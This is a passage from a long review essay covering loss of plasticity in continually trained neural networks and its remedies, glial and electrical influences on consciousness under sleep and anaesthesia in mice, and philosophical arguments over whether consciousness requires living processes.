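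The replacement rate determines how often the program replaces a unit. At a rate of 1 in 10,000 per step, a layer of 1,000 units has an average of 1,000 × 0.0001 = 0.1 replacements per step, or one every ten steps. The actual pace is slightly slower because the program leaves units below the minimum age out of this calculation. Dohare and colleagues used a much lower rate for the photograph task, in which the program replaced one unit in a 512-unit layer about every 200 steps.

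A new unit's outgoing weights start at zero, so at first it has no effect on the network's output and cannot disrupt what the network has learned. The zero weights also give the unit a score of zero, so without the age limit the program might replace it before gradient descent could make it useful. Removing the old unit changes the output, but usually only slightly, because the program chooses a unit that was contributing little.

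Continual backpropagation maintained accuracy over 5,000 ImageNet tasks and did better than the other methods the group tried. In the photograph task, the group started with five classes and added five more at a time. By the end, the ordinary network was 5% less accurate than one trained from scratch on all 100 classes, but a network with continual backpropagation showed no such loss.

Dohare and colleagues conclude that gradient descent is not enough, and that lasting learning needs a continual source of randomness. Their results only partly support this. On the ImageNet tasks, L2 regularisation, which keeps pulling the weights towards zero, also allowed the network to improve over 5,000 tasks, although it adds no random changes. On another series of tasks, using images of digits with scrambled pixels, L2 regularisation slowed the decline but did not prevent it.

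### Remedies that replace no units

Later work has made it more doubtful that a network must replace its units. Robine and colleagues developed an alternative called load balancing, which is designed to keep every unit active for about half its inputs. A unit that is active half the time can provide one bit of information about which kind of input it has received, which is the maximum. A unit that is active 5% of the time provides only about 0.29 bits on average, and a dead one provides none.

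After each batch of examples, the program checks how often each unit has been active recently. If the unit has been active too rarely, the program adds 0.001 to its total before applying ReLU. If it has been active too often, the program subtracts 0.001. This can prevent a unit from dying, and it doesn't discard anything the unit has learned.

Load balancing outperformed continual backpropagation on both the ImageNet and photograph tasks. On ImageNet, it raised accuracy by about one percentage point over the same network without it. The group could detect this small gain only because it tested every method on the same sequences of tasks. Another version, which rescaled the signals within each layer to a standard average and spread and used L2 regularisation, did even better on ImageNet without controlling activity directly. Its units varied widely in how often they were active, and forcing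 them all to be active 50% of the time reduced accuracy by about half a point. Aiming for an even balance is therefore useful but not necessary.

*Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (Rosseau, Müller and Nowé, 2026) presents AdamO, an optimiser that treats each unit's incoming weights as a vector and pushes the vectors in a layer towards length one and towards right angles with each other. A dead unit gets no signal from the task, but the push towards right angles can still move its vector as the vectors of active units change, which may bring the unit back into use. In tests on image recognition and video games, AdamO matched or outperformed existing remedies and added only a few per cent to the training time. *Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler method that scales down the weights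 at every step.

Other researchers have refined replacement. *Calibrated Partial Resets* (2026) describes a method that changes every unit to some degree, with larger changes for less useful units. The method kept performance from collapsing over 400 million steps of a simulated walking task.

Replacing units can also fail to help. In *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026), continual backpropagation generally did no better than the unmodified learning method on a set of simulated robot tasks. The paper suggests that those networks could learn new behaviour but had trouble keeping what they had already learned. If so, replacing units would not address the problem, because it is meant to keep a network able to learn new things.

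### Larger models and gradual change

Most of these experiments used small networks and sudden changes of task, and both may exaggerate the loss of plasticity. In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, Liu and Mou (2026) turned one task into the next in small steps, for example by mixing old and new images in changing proportions. The networks lost much less plasticity than after abrupt changes. Liu and Mou argue that small steps allow gradient descent to follow a good solution as it shifts, whereas a sudden change can leave the network stuck in a bad one.

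Language models are a more realistic case. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained models on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens (words or parts of words) at a time. After each round of eight, they copied the model, trained the copy on Vietnamese and measured how quickly it learned. Early rounds generally helped the larger models, presumably because some knowledge carried over. But after enough rounds, models of every size learned Vietnamese more slowly. The slowdown was fairly small, and the largest model had only 314 million parameters, not counting those that represent individual tokens.

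The group fitted a formula to the point at which learning began to get worse:

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269

Here T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks of training and P is the number of parameters. The table applies this formula to four model sizes. The last two are well beyond the range the group tested.

| Parameters | Blocks before learning slows | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 4–5 | 0.02 trillion |
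| 314 million | 138 | 0.7 trillion |
| 1 billion | 360 | 1.8 trillion |
| 7 billion | 1,800 | 9 trillion |

A model ten times larger lasts only about 6.7 times as long, so increasing the size delays the problem without solving it. Gradual change may not solve it either. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained three of their smaller models on all eight languages mixed together, with no change of task, and these models also became slower to learn Vietnamese.

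Dead units cannot fully explain why learning got worse in these models. The share of inactive units rose in two of the models that the group examined most closely. In a smaller model, with 12 million parameters, the share stopped rising after the fifth round, but learning continued to get worse. It is therefore hard to predict whether replacing units would help large language models.

### What the comparison with brains supports

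Any system that learns for a long time with a limited number of units has to keep some of them able to change. Newborn neurons may help do this in the mouse hippocampus. An artificial network may face a similar problem, but load balancing and AdamO can address it without replacing units. A continual learner may therefore need some of the benefits of turnover without having to replace its units.

The resemblance between continual backpropagation and neurogenesis is also fairly loose. The hippocampus loses many of its young neurons and keeps most of its established ones, whereas continual backpropagation protects new units and removes established ones that contribute little. Dohare and colleagues trace the idea to a long line of methods that generate and test features, rather than to neurogenesis. The first of these was Pandemonium, a pattern-recognition scheme Oliver Selfridge described in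 1959.

The neocortex also fits the analogy poorly, because it keeps its neurons for life and still goes on learning. In this respect it looks more like a network with load balancing than one with continual backpropagation. If different parts of the brain resemble competing remedies, the resemblances are poor evidence about how those parts work.

Animal experiments could test the comparison more directly. If new neurons prevent the kind of decline seen in artificial networks, blocking neurogenesis should do little harm at first and more harm as an animal learns more tasks. An equal deficit on the first task and the fiftieth would suggest that new neurons do something else, such as keeping similar memories distinct. The usual experiments, which train mice on one or a few tasks, are too short to distinguish these possibilities.

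### Learning after release

Most language models in use do not face this problem after release, because they stop changing. Dohare and colleagues noted in 2024 that developers freeze the weights before releasing a model, and that further training on new data tends to have too much effect or too little. In June 2026 Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues still described continual learning as a frontier for language models. They suggest it could help a model keep up with events after its training data end, or help a coding program adapt to unfamiliar software without relying entirely on long prompts. Robine and colleagues wrote the same year that training a new model from scratch is a common remedy but often impractically expensive.

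A model with frozen weights can still use new information in its prompt. If a user gives it the rules of an unfamiliar game, it may play by them for the rest of the conversation. But its weights do not change, so the next conversation starts without the rules unless a person or another program supplies them again. A person who learns the game can remember it the next day and improve with practice over months. Released models generally do not learn cumulatively in this way, although artificial networks in the laboratory can keep changing their weights throughout a long series of tasks.

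## Glia, metabolism and electric fields in sleep, anaesthesia and wakefulness

Because there is no agreed test for consciousness in machines, researchers study it mainly in people, who can describe their experiences, and in animals that lose and regain responsiveness much as people do. Several non-neuronal processes that affect learning also change when an animal falls asleep, wakes up or goes under anaesthesia. But a process can change along with consciousness, or control how alert an animal is, without being part of experience.

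### Measuring consciousness in people and mice

Klatzmann and Doerig (2026), in *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI*, distinguish studies that compare states, such as dreaming and dreamless sleep, from studies that compare the contents of experience. In a study of contents, for example, researchers flash a faint picture many times, ask the person after each flash whether they saw it, and compare brain activity on the seen and unseen trials. The picture and the person's alertness stay roughly constant, so a difference in brain activity is more likely to reflect the experience itself. The experiments on glia below all compare states, which differ in many ways besides experience.

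Both methods ultimately depend on what people report. Mice cannot report anything, so researchers usually rely on the righting reflex. An awake mouse placed on its back turns over, and a mouse that fails to do so counts as unconscious.

| Measure | What it shows directly | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Righting reflex | The animal can turn over | A weak or paralysed animal may still be conscious |
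| Response to a command | The person can hear, understand and move | An unresponsive person may be having vivid experiences |
| Report after waking | The person remembers an experience | The drug may have prevented the memory from forming |
| Brain rhythms | Large groups of neurons are active in a certain pattern | The pattern may reflect contact with the surroundings rather than experience |

*Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization* (Kordas, 2026) describes people who stopped responding under ketamine but later reported vivid experiences, whereas people who were equally unresponsive under propofol or xenon did not. Other researchers repeatedly woke people from sleep or sedation and asked what they had been experiencing. None of the brain-wave measures they examined tracked only whether someone had been having an experience.

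### Astrocyte calcium under anaesthesia

*General anesthesia selectively disrupts astrocyte calcium signaling in the awake mouse cortex* (Thrane, Rangroo Thrane and colleagues, 2012) compared calcium signals in awake and anaesthetised mice. Isoflurane, urethane, and a mixture of ketamine and xylazine all suppressed the astrocytes' signals, both spontaneous ones and those evoked by touching the whiskers. The drugs did this even at doses too low to change how neurons responded to the touch.

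Anaesthetics therefore seem able to affect astrocytes without first silencing neurons. *Astroglial dysfunctions drive aberrant synaptogenesis and social behavioral deficits in mice* (2019) supports this with a different anaesthetic, sevoflurane, which changed the baseline calcium level in young astrocytes even when a toxin blocked neurons' impulses.

Anaesthetics suppress calcium signals in astrocytes, but this may not be how they remove consciousness. The signals that Thrane and colleagues measured depend on the calcium channel IP3R2, and mice born without this channel are awake and active. Losing these signals therefore does not seem to be enough to abolish consciousness, although the smaller calcium signals that the mice keep might matter more.

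Microglia become more active under anaesthesia. In *Microglial calcium signaling is attuned to neuronal activity in awake mice* (2020), a strong dose of isoflurane cut calcium signals in excitatory neurons by 91%. Calcium activity in microglial branches started to rise about six minutes after anaesthesia began and peaked after 10 to 20 minutes, at nearly four times its usual level. The delay suggests that the microglia were responding to the drop in neuronal activity rather than causing it.

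### Astrocytes and the rhythms of the cortex

In deep sleep, large groups of cortical neurons fire and fall silent together. Electrodes record this as slow waves, at 0.5 to 4 cycles a second according to *Astrocyte regulation of behavioral outputs* (2025). Attention and the processing of sights and sounds are associated with faster rhythms, at 30 to 100 cycles a second.

Poskanzer and Yuste (2016), in *Astrocytes regulate cortical state switching in vivo*, tested whether astrocytes can cause a switch to the slow rhythm. In the mouse cortex, calcium rose in astrocytes before the surrounding circuit switched spontaneously, and the circuit also switched when the researchers activated astrocytes with light. Glutamate outside the cells rose during both kinds of switch, so they concluded that astrocytes trigger the slow rhythm by changing glutamate levels. A 2020 review, *Astrocytes*, points out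 that the experiments had not ruled out changes in potassium, which also affects how easily neurons fire.

This experiment provides better evidence of causation than the anaesthetic studies, because the researchers controlled the astrocytes directly. But the two sets of results seem to conflict, since activating astrocytes pushes the cortex into a rhythm typical of sleep, while anaesthetics, which also produce a sleep-like state, suppress astrocytes.

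In *Norepinephrine links astrocytic activity to regulation of cortical state*, Reitman, Tse and colleagues (2023) imaged the visual cortex of awake mice on a running wheel and used pupil size, which increases with arousal, to track how alert the mice were. Astrocyte calcium correlated more strongly with pupil size than with running speed (0.51 versus 0.21 in six mice), and it rose after noradrenaline did. The astrocytes still responded to arousal after the researchers inhibited nearby neurons, so their activity did not simply reflect that of local neurons.

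Calcium in the astrocytes rose just as the cortex returned from a fast rhythm to a slow one. To test whether the astrocytes helped to cause this shift, the group deleted one type of alpha-1 noradrenaline receptor from them. Neurons were more active in four mice with the deletion than in four without it. In electrical recordings, five mice with the deletion had a stronger fast rhythm while running and a weaker slow rhythm after stopping than nine mice without it.

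Astrocytes therefore appear to act as a delayed brake. Noradrenaline makes the cortex more alert by acting on neurons, but it also activates astrocytes, which later help the cortex to settle, much as they make a struggling zebrafish give up. This braking would be strongest in an alert animal, which would explain why astrocyte calcium can be high during waking and still push the cortex towards a slower rhythm.

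All the mice in these recordings were awake, whether or not they had the receptor, and the slow rhythm of a resting, awake mouse differs from the rhythms of sleep. The deletion therefore changed waking brain activity without making the mice unconscious. Reitman and colleagues did not test whether it also changed what the mice perceived. Such a change is plausible, because animals tend to do worse at sensory tasks when the slow rhythm is strong. Lim, Wei and colleagues (2026) link astrocytes to changes in how the whole brain processes sensation and movement in *Astrocyte-induced internal state transitions reshape brainwide sensory, integrative, and motor computations*, but they did not measure experience either.

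### Switching glia on and removing them

Other groups have manipulated glia and measured how animals sleep or respond to anaesthetics. *Cortical astrocytes independently regulate sleep depth and duration via separate GPCR pathways* reports that one signalling pathway in astrocytes regulates how deeply animals sleep and another regulates how long. Astrocytes may promote sleep partly through adenosine, which was also the messenger in the zebrafish experiments.

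The effect of activating astrocytes depends on where they are in the brain. *Parabrachial nucleus astrocytes regulate wakefulness and isoflurane anesthesia in mice* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) used engineered receptors to switch astrocytes on or off in a part of the brainstem that helps to keep animals awake. Activating them promoted wakefulness and made mice recover sooner from isoflurane. *Activation of astrocytes in the basal forebrain in mice facilitates isoflurane-induced loss* (2023) found that activating astrocytes in the basal forebrain made mice lose consciousness more easily and take longer to recover.

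These opposite results are easier to explain if astrocytes alter the neurons around them, some of which promote waking and others sleep. They are hard to reconcile with the idea that astrocyte activity produces consciousness wherever it occurs.

In 2023, two groups reported that mice without microglia recovered from anaesthesia sooner. He et al. noticed this by accident, and found that the mice also took longer to go under. Cao et al. measured recovery by the return of the righting reflex, and found that recovery time returned to normal once the microglia had grown back. Drugs that kill microglia have side effects, but deleting just one receptor, P2Y12, from the microglia also sped up recovery.

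Microglia therefore seem to strengthen the effect of anaesthetics, at least in mice. Removing them made the animals harder to anaesthetise, but should have made it easier if microglia were a source of experience. He and colleagues also found that removing microglia made neurons less active in regions that are normally active under anaesthesia, and more active in regions that help animals to wake. These changes could explain the faster recovery even if microglia contribute nothing directly to consciousness.

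### Energy use

The brain's energy use also changes with consciousness, though not in a simple way. Kordas describes a study of 160 healthy men that measured metabolism in the thalamus, which relays signals to and from the cortex. Under propofol, sevoflurane and dexmedetomidine, but not under a form of ketamine, the measurements distinguished men who were still aware of their surroundings from men who were not. Because neurons use energy to signal, changes in metabolism may simply follow changes in neuronal activity.

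In 2019 Ramadasan-Nair and colleagues altered metabolism directly by deleting a gene that mitochondria need to produce energy efficiently. They deleted it only from the astrocytes of adult mice. The mice went under anaesthesia normally but were slow to wake. Astrocytes evidently need a good energy supply to help the brain recover from anaesthesia, perhaps because they have to clear glutamate and potassium as neurons become active again. This result is consistent with astrocyte metabolism being an enabling condition.

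### A theory that places consciousness in astrocytes

Klatzmann and Doerig cite Robertson's *The Astroglia Syncytial Theory of Consciousness* (2025) for the proposal that astrocytes are necessary for conscious processing. Robertson goes further and claims that consciousness occurs in the astrocytes rather than the neurons. He starts from the problem of how the brain combines information. When someone watches a red ball roll past, different groups of neurons process its colour, shape and movement at slightly different times. Researchers have found no central place where the results come together, yet the person sees one ball.

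Robertson argues that astrocytes do the combining. A human astrocyte contacts up to 2 million synapses. Channels called gap junctions link it to its neighbours, forming a network (the syncytium of the title) that extends throughout the cortex. He had proposed in 2002 that calcium waves carry information through this network, and *Recent Advances in Brain Physiology and Cognitive Processing* explains how such waves might broadcast it across the brain. Critics objected that calcium waves are too slow for conscious perception.

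The new version of the theory relies on electrical signals instead. Astrocytes do not fire impulses, but their voltage changes when nearby neurons are active. Robertson cites an experiment in which electrical signals crossed a bridge of astrocytes between two separate groups of neurons. He also cites evidence that the astrocyte network has very low electrical resistance, which keeps all its cells at nearly the same voltage. In his view, the network could therefore unite information from the whole cortex within a few hundred milliseconds.

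This shared voltage is also a serious difficulty for the theory. If all the astrocytes have the same voltage, the network carries only one number at any moment, which is not enough to distinguish a red ball on the left from a green cup on the right. Local differences in calcium could carry more detail, but relying on them would bring back the problem of speed.

Robertson's most direct evidence comes from mice that received transplanted human astrocytes and then learned better than ordinary mice. He infers that they were also more conscious, because he takes consciousness to be the basis of this kind of learning. But better learning has other possible causes, such as stronger synapses. His reasoning would also imply that an artificial network becomes more conscious whenever engineers improve its training.

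Removing the gap junctions is a better test. In 2009 Lutz and colleagues studied mice whose astrocytes lacked the two main proteins that form these junctions. The mice had abnormal myelin and did worse on tests of movement and spatial memory, but they were awake and could take the tests. So by the usual behavioural standards, a mouse can apparently be conscious without a normal astrocyte network.

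*Epistemological implications of astroglia scientific research* (2025) proposes, more modestly, that astrocytes' control of the brain's internal chemistry underlies the capacity to feel, which is necessary but not sufficient for consciousness. Robertson himself quotes Agid and Magistretti's view that astrocytes are "likely a necessary, if not sufficient, condition". Human brains may well need astrocytes to be conscious, since neurons soon malfunction if nothing clears the glutamate and potassium around them, but that would not mean that experience occurs in the astrocytes.

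### Electric fields

Currents flowing in and out of neurons create weak electric fields in the surrounding tissue. In 2002 Johnjoe McFadden proposed that consciousness is the information in the brain's electromagnetic field. *Computing with electromagnetic fields rather than binary digits* (2025) presents the theory as an explanation of why conscious perception often coincides with neurons firing in synchrony.

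The electric fields of separate neurons add together, so synchrony makes the total field much stronger. If 10,000 similar neurons produce their fields at the same moment, the total is 10,000 times the field of one neuron. If they fire at random moments, the fields largely cancel and the total is typically only about 100 times that of one neuron (the square root of 10,000). The field therefore reflects what many neurons are doing together, and McFadden argues that, as a single physical thing, it could unite information held in separate cells.

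Neurons' activity produces electric fields, which can in turn influence neurons. In 2011 Anastassiou and colleagues applied weak fields to slices of rat cortex. The fields changed the neurons' voltage by less than half a millivolt, far too little to make a resting neuron fire, but they shifted the timing of impulses in neurons that were already active. In 2019 Chiang and colleagues found that slow waves of activity in slices of mouse hippocampus could cross a complete cut, as long as the two pieces lay close together. No synapses or gap junctions connected the pieces, so an electric field is the most likely explanation.

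These experiments show that a wiring diagram can leave out a real influence on neurons, but not that the field is conscious. Very strong synchrony can also accompany a loss of consciousness, as in deep sleep and some epileptic seizures. McFadden can reply that the information in the field matters more than its strength, but then he needs a way to tell whether experience follows the information in the field or in the neurons producing it.

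Even if the theory were true, it would not imply that consciousness requires life. A program running on ordinary chips might lack the right kind of field, however exactly it simulated a brain, but a machine designed to compute with fields might have one. *Computing with electromagnetic fields* proposes such machines as a route to conscious AI.

### Microtubules

Microtubules are protein tubes that give cells their shape and act as tracks for moving materials. In the 1990s, the physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff proposed that consciousness depends on quantum processes inside microtubules. Many physicists doubt that quantum states could last long enough in warm, wet tissue to affect the brain.

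In 2024 Khan and colleagues tested a related prediction, that anaesthetics work partly by acting on microtubules. They gave rats epothilone B, a drug that stabilises microtubules, and then exposed them to isoflurane. The treated rats took about a minute longer on average to lose the righting reflex. The group concluded that a built-up tolerance to isoflurane could not account for the delay.

The result suggests that microtubules affect how quickly isoflurane works, but it is weak evidence for a quantum theory because it has several possible explanations that do not require a quantum process. Neurons depend on microtubules to carry supplies to their synapses, so the drug may have changed ordinary signalling. It could also have altered the rats' breathing, and so how quickly the gas reached their brains, or the muscle control they needed to turn over. Repeating the experiment with an injected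 anaesthetic, while recording from neurons, would help to separate these explanations.

### Dendrites that lose contact with the cell body

Many neurons keep firing under anaesthesia, and neuronal explanations have to account for this. One promising explanation concerns the large pyramidal neurons in layer 5 of the cortex, a major source of its output. Each has a long dendrite that reaches towards the brain's surface. Signals from the senses arrive mainly near the cell body, while the far end of the dendrite receives feedback from other parts of the cortex. The neuron can combine the two, for instance by responding more strongly to a sound the animal expects.

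In 2020 Suzuki and Larkum stimulated the far ends of these dendrites in mice. As Kordas explains, this made the cell bodies fire strongly when the mice were awake but not when they were anaesthetised. Under anaesthesia, the dendrites had become uncoupled from the rest of the cell. Coupling also required neuromodulators and signals from parts of the thalamus that communicate widely with the cortex. A neuron under anaesthesia might therefore still respond to sound but no longer combine that input with feedback from elsewhere in the brain.

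This fits the effects of propofol in people, which leaves basic auditory and visual networks relatively intact but reduces communication among higher regions. Kordas also describes an experiment in which anaesthesia made layer 5 neurons across the mouse cortex fire in synchrony, while other cortical cells did not consistently do so. The experiment included nine awake mice and eight under each anaesthetic.

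The dendritic explanation is more specific than the glial ones, because it identifies a particular combination of signals that fails. But anaesthetics change much else at the same time, so uncoupling may not be what causes unconsciousness. Ketamine could provide a test. If dendrites were uncoupled under ketamine in people who later reported vivid experiences from that time, uncoupling could not be enough to abolish experience. Glia may also help control the coupling, since astrocytes respond to several of the same neuromodulators as neurons.

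Even if consciousness depends on this coupling, it need not depend on living cells. Klatzmann and Doerig note that researchers have linked dendritic integration to consciousness experimentally, but have not ruled out that non-biological systems could reproduce the features that matter.

### Changing glia while neurons stay the same

The experiments are good evidence that glia influence arousal in mice. To show that glia contribute to experience in their own right, researchers would have to change a glial process and find that experience changed while neuronal activity stayed the same. None of the studies cited here does this. The low-dose experiment by Thrane and colleagues comes closest, because astrocyte signals fell while neurons responded normally to a touch on the whiskers. But the group compared only that one neuronal response and did not measure what the mice experienced. Neuronal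 activity changed both when Reitman's group altered astrocytes and when He's group removed microglia.

If a safe drug that acted selectively on astrocytes existed, a study could compare seen and unseen pictures in people who had taken it. If the visual cortex responded to a faint picture exactly as before, but people stopped reporting that they saw it, that would show that astrocytes affect something beyond the first stages of vision. It would not show that astrocytes act independently of neurons, because neurons control speech, so a person's report cannot change unless the activity of some neurons changes too.

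## The case that consciousness depends on living processes

Animal experiments cannot show what every possible conscious being needs, so people who think consciousness depends on life rely on philosophical arguments, most of which include some premises from biology.

### Searle's original view

The philosopher John Searle introduced the term "biological naturalism" for his view that consciousness is a higher-level feature of the brain, produced by processes in its cells. In 1980 he argued that no computer could understand anything merely by running a program, just as simulating a rainstorm does not make anyone wet. He did not restrict minds to living things, though. As Bishop and Nasuto (2026) note in *From Maps to Metabolism*, he accepted that a machine could think if it had the same causal powers as a brain.

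A simulated rainstorm is not wet, but a simulated calculation is a real calculation. People disagree about which of the two consciousness resembles, so the rainstorm comparison does not settle whether a program could be conscious. The neuroscientist Anil Seth accepts this in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025). In his view, a simulated brain is guaranteed to be conscious only if consciousness is a computation.

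Seth uses "biological naturalism" in a different sense, which is now common. He means that only living systems are conscious, though not necessarily all of them, so bacteria may have no experience. He also allows for forms of life that are not based on carbon.

### Whether a brain's function separates from its material

The same program can run on many different computers because engineers design the hardware so that its physical details do not affect the result. Seth doubts that brains work like this, and argues roughly as follows:

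1. A silicon computer can be conscious only if silicon can carry out the processes on which consciousness depends.
2. In a brain, what the cells do depends closely on their material.
3. So silicon may be unable to carry out those processes.

One of his examples, from the philosopher Rosa Cao, is nitric oxide, a signalling molecule that passes straight through cell membranes. An artificial neuron would have to detect it at an enormous number of places, not just at synapses. Another example is a 2023 study by Chintaluri and Vogels, which suggests that neurons fire some of their impulses to prevent a build-up of harmful chemicals, so these impulses would help maintain the cell as well as carry signals.

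Seth also draws on Geoffrey Hinton's idea of "mortal computation". An ordinary computer uses energy to keep every 1 distinct from every 0, so that a program gives the same result on any machine and can be run on another when one fails. Hinton proposed saving this energy by letting a program adapt to the quirks of one piece of hardware. The program would then be lost when that hardware failed. Brains use so little energy that Seth thinks they must compute in this way, if they compute at all.

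These examples make the second premise plausible, but the conclusion follows only if experience depends on the details that silicon cannot reproduce. A chip does not produce the chemicals that some impulses keep in check, so it would not need those impulses for maintenance. The dispute is over whether leaving them out would change any experience.

Non-living systems can also depend on the material they are made of. Seth himself describes work from the 1990s in which Adrian Thompson used a process modelled on evolution to configure silicon chips. Some of the resulting circuits worked only because of where their components lay relative to the power supply, and others worked only at a certain room temperature. Nobody could have reliably copied these circuits from a diagram of their logic.

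Researchers can test part of the second premise. A description of a system is causally closed if adding finer details would not improve its predictions. Computers are closed in this sense by design, but Seth argues that brains may not be. The experiments with noradrenaline in the mouse hippocampus support his argument, because astrocytes changed the strength of synapses in a way that the activity of the connected neurons did not predict. But a model that also tracked the astrocytes might be closed, and a computer could run that model, so the experiments do not show that every computational description of the brain is incomplete.

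### Experience and the regulation of a living body

Seth also makes a positive case for the importance of life, starting from predictive processing. According to this theory, the brain perceives by guessing what causes its sensory signals and correcting the guess when the signals differ from its predictions.

1. What we experience is the content of the brain's best guesses.
2. Some of these guesses concern the state of the body, and the brain makes them mainly to keep the body alive.
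3. Each living cell also keeps itself alive, by a process of the same kind.
4. So experience is continuous with the self-maintenance of living matter, and probably depends on it.

To regulate the body, the brain has to anticipate what the body will need. For example, blood pressure rises briefly when a person stands up, which prevents fainting. Seth suggests that guesses about the outside world give us experiences of objects in space, whereas guesses used to control the body give us emotions and moods, which feel good or bad. An attractive feature of his account is that it explains why these two kinds of experience differ, which a list of brain regions would not.

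The third premise relies on autopoiesis, or self-production. A car factory makes cars but does not make itself, whereas a cell makes the enzymes and the membrane of which it consists. To connect this with prediction, Seth uses the free energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed. An organism survives only while it stays in a narrow range of states, such as a body temperature near 37°C. The surprise of a sensory signal s is −ln p(s), where p(s) is the signal's probability according to the organism's model of itself and its surroundings. A signal with a probability of 0.5 has a surprise of 0.7, and one with a probability of 0.01 has a surprise of 4.6. The organism cannot calculate this directly, but it can reduce a related quantity, the free energy:

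F = −ln p(s) + D

D measures how far the organism's guess about what caused the signal is from the best possible guess. Because D is never negative, the free energy F is never lower than the surprise. An overheated animal can lower F by improving its guess about why it feels hot, or by moving into the shade so that the signal returns to what it expects.

Physicists use "free energy" for a different quantity, the energy available to do work, which matters in metabolism. Seth suggests that the two may in some physical sense be the same thing, but acknowledges that researchers still dispute this. One link he cites is Landauer's principle, under which erasing a bit of information takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. But the principle applies to computer memory as much as to brains, so it ties information to physics in general rather than to life.

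The step from the third premise to the conclusion is also weak. Brains may well have evolved to regulate bodies, but a capacity can outgrow the need that produced it. Eyes evolved in animals that had to find food, but a camera can focus an image and has no need for food. Seth distinguishes the claim that we can understand human experience only by considering that we are alive from the stronger claim that experience depends on living material. His argument supports the first claim much better than the second. He leans towards the second, but says his case may be entirely wrong.

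Seth mentions a more specific proposal about how feeling depends on living material. The biochemist Nick Lane suggests that feeling has its basis in the voltage across a bacterium's membrane. Metabolism maintains this voltage, which reflects the cell's condition. Lane thinks the electric fields of mitochondria play a similar part in animals, and that anaesthetics work by disrupting these fields. If he is right, a simulation of the signals between neurons would leave out the source of feeling. But anaesthetics affect many other parts of a cell, and, as with McFadden's theory, a field's influence on neurons does not show that it produces experience.

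### Spiders, corals and the limits of prediction

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, agrees that biology matters to consciousness but thinks Seth was wrong to base his case on prediction. He objects to the ambitious version of the theory, in which everything an organism does serves to reduce surprise.

A male funnel-web spider ambushes passing prey from his den, where his surroundings are predictable. No female will come to him there, so he must go out and take risks to mate. Godfrey-Smith points out that males who always avoided surprise would leave no offspring. In an earlier book, Seth had answered a similar objection by saying that an organism must let some things change so that others can stay the same. That explains why a hungry animal leaves its den, but not why a well-fed one leaves to reproduce.

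Corals that release their eggs and sperm into the sea are an even clearer case. If a coral times the release well, its eggs and sperm meet those of other corals, but the coral never receives any signal of whether this happened. Good timing therefore cannot make its future sensations more predictable. The result does affect the population, because genes for good timing spread, but Godfrey-Smith thinks that calling this "prediction" turns the word into a metaphor.

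The objection only slightly weakens the idea that emotions help to regulate the body, since a brain could use prediction for that without using it for everything. It is a bigger problem for the link between experience and metabolism, because Seth's argument for that link depends on perception and the survival of cells being versions of a single process. This is less likely if reducing surprise is only one of the things that organisms do.

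### Rhythms that spread across the nervous system

In an earlier talk, Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, bases his own case on electrical activity:

1. Nervous systems combine signals between particular cells with electrical rhythms that spread across large areas.
2. These rhythms change with attention, sleep and anaesthesia, even in animals as different as people and flies.
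3. Today's computers have no comparable activity.
4. So today's computers are probably not conscious, whatever program they run.

Some evidence for the second premise comes from Bruno van Swinderen's work on fruit flies. In 2003 he and Ralph Greenspan moved an object across a fly's field of view and recorded two brain rhythms. The faster one, at 20 to 30 cycles a second, was sensitive to the object's shape and changed when the fly received a reward. It became much weaker when the fly was in a sleep-like state, while the slower rhythm did not.

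In 2020 Grabowska and colleagues showed flies two objects that flickered at different rates, so they could tell which object a fly was attending to from brain activity at the matching rate. Flies normally preferred the larger object. When the researchers activated a reward circuit to make the smaller one more attractive, the flies attended to it more, and their brains' own fast rhythm synchronised with its flicker.

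Godfrey-Smith also thinks these rhythms resemble experience. At any moment a person is attending to something, while other sights and sounds, the feeling of the body, and a mood also affect the experience. A large-scale pattern of activity that many influences disturb at once would naturally have this character.

But attention differs from experience, and the flies could not report what they experienced. The studies of people woken from sleep or sedation also found no brain-wave measure that tracked only whether someone had been having an experience. Godfrey-Smith also reports an objection from the philosopher Ned Block. Electric lights flicker at rates that might disturb the brain's rhythms, so if those rhythms mattered so much, we might expect the flicker to have obvious effects on experience. Godfrey-Smith calls this a good question and leaves it open.

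In mice, astrocytes help shift the cortex between fast and slow rhythms, so on this view they could affect consciousness by changing those rhythms. However, the view does not require astrocytes if something else can produce the same patterns. It does not require life either, and Godfrey-Smith thinks that an artificial system might be conscious without being alive if it had the right kind of physical activity, senses and a point of view.

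### Electrical and chemical signals

Block also thinks that consciousness may depend on features of the brain below the level of computation, as *Peirce's revenge on the Chinese Room* explains. For comparison, a mechanical calculator and an electronic one can add the same numbers, but one uses gears and the other transistors. Computational functionalists think that only the brain's computations matter for consciousness, while Block thinks that the physical mechanisms that carry them out might matter too.

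In people, and in any other animals that are conscious, brain-like computations always occur together with biological mechanisms, so we cannot tell by observing these animals which of the two consciousness depends on. If it depends on the mechanisms, a computer could perform the same computations as a brain and still have no experience.

Block's example of such a mechanism is the constant alternation between electrical signals within neurons and chemical signals between them. Godfrey-Smith replies that this arrangement has practical advantages. A brain that relied only on spreading chemicals would be slow, while one that relied only on direct electrical connections would be fast but hard to rewire through learning. Animals with complex nervous systems might therefore have evolved both kinds of signal even if neither had anything to do with experience. Block needs a reason to think that the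 alternation produces experience, beyond the fact that animals have it.

Astrocytes take part in the chemical signalling, but neurons alternate between electrical and chemical signals without them. If Block's suggestion is right, glial signalling adds little to it.

### Computation that depends on energy and scale

Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru (2026) reject the choice between computation and biology. They accept that brains compute, but argue that brains do so in a way that cannot be separated from living matter. Closer To Truth's *Malinkovic and Aru’s Biological Computationalism* and *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (2025) summarise the view, which amounts to this argument:

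1. Brains mix continuous changes with discrete events, work at many scales at once, and operate under tight limits on energy.
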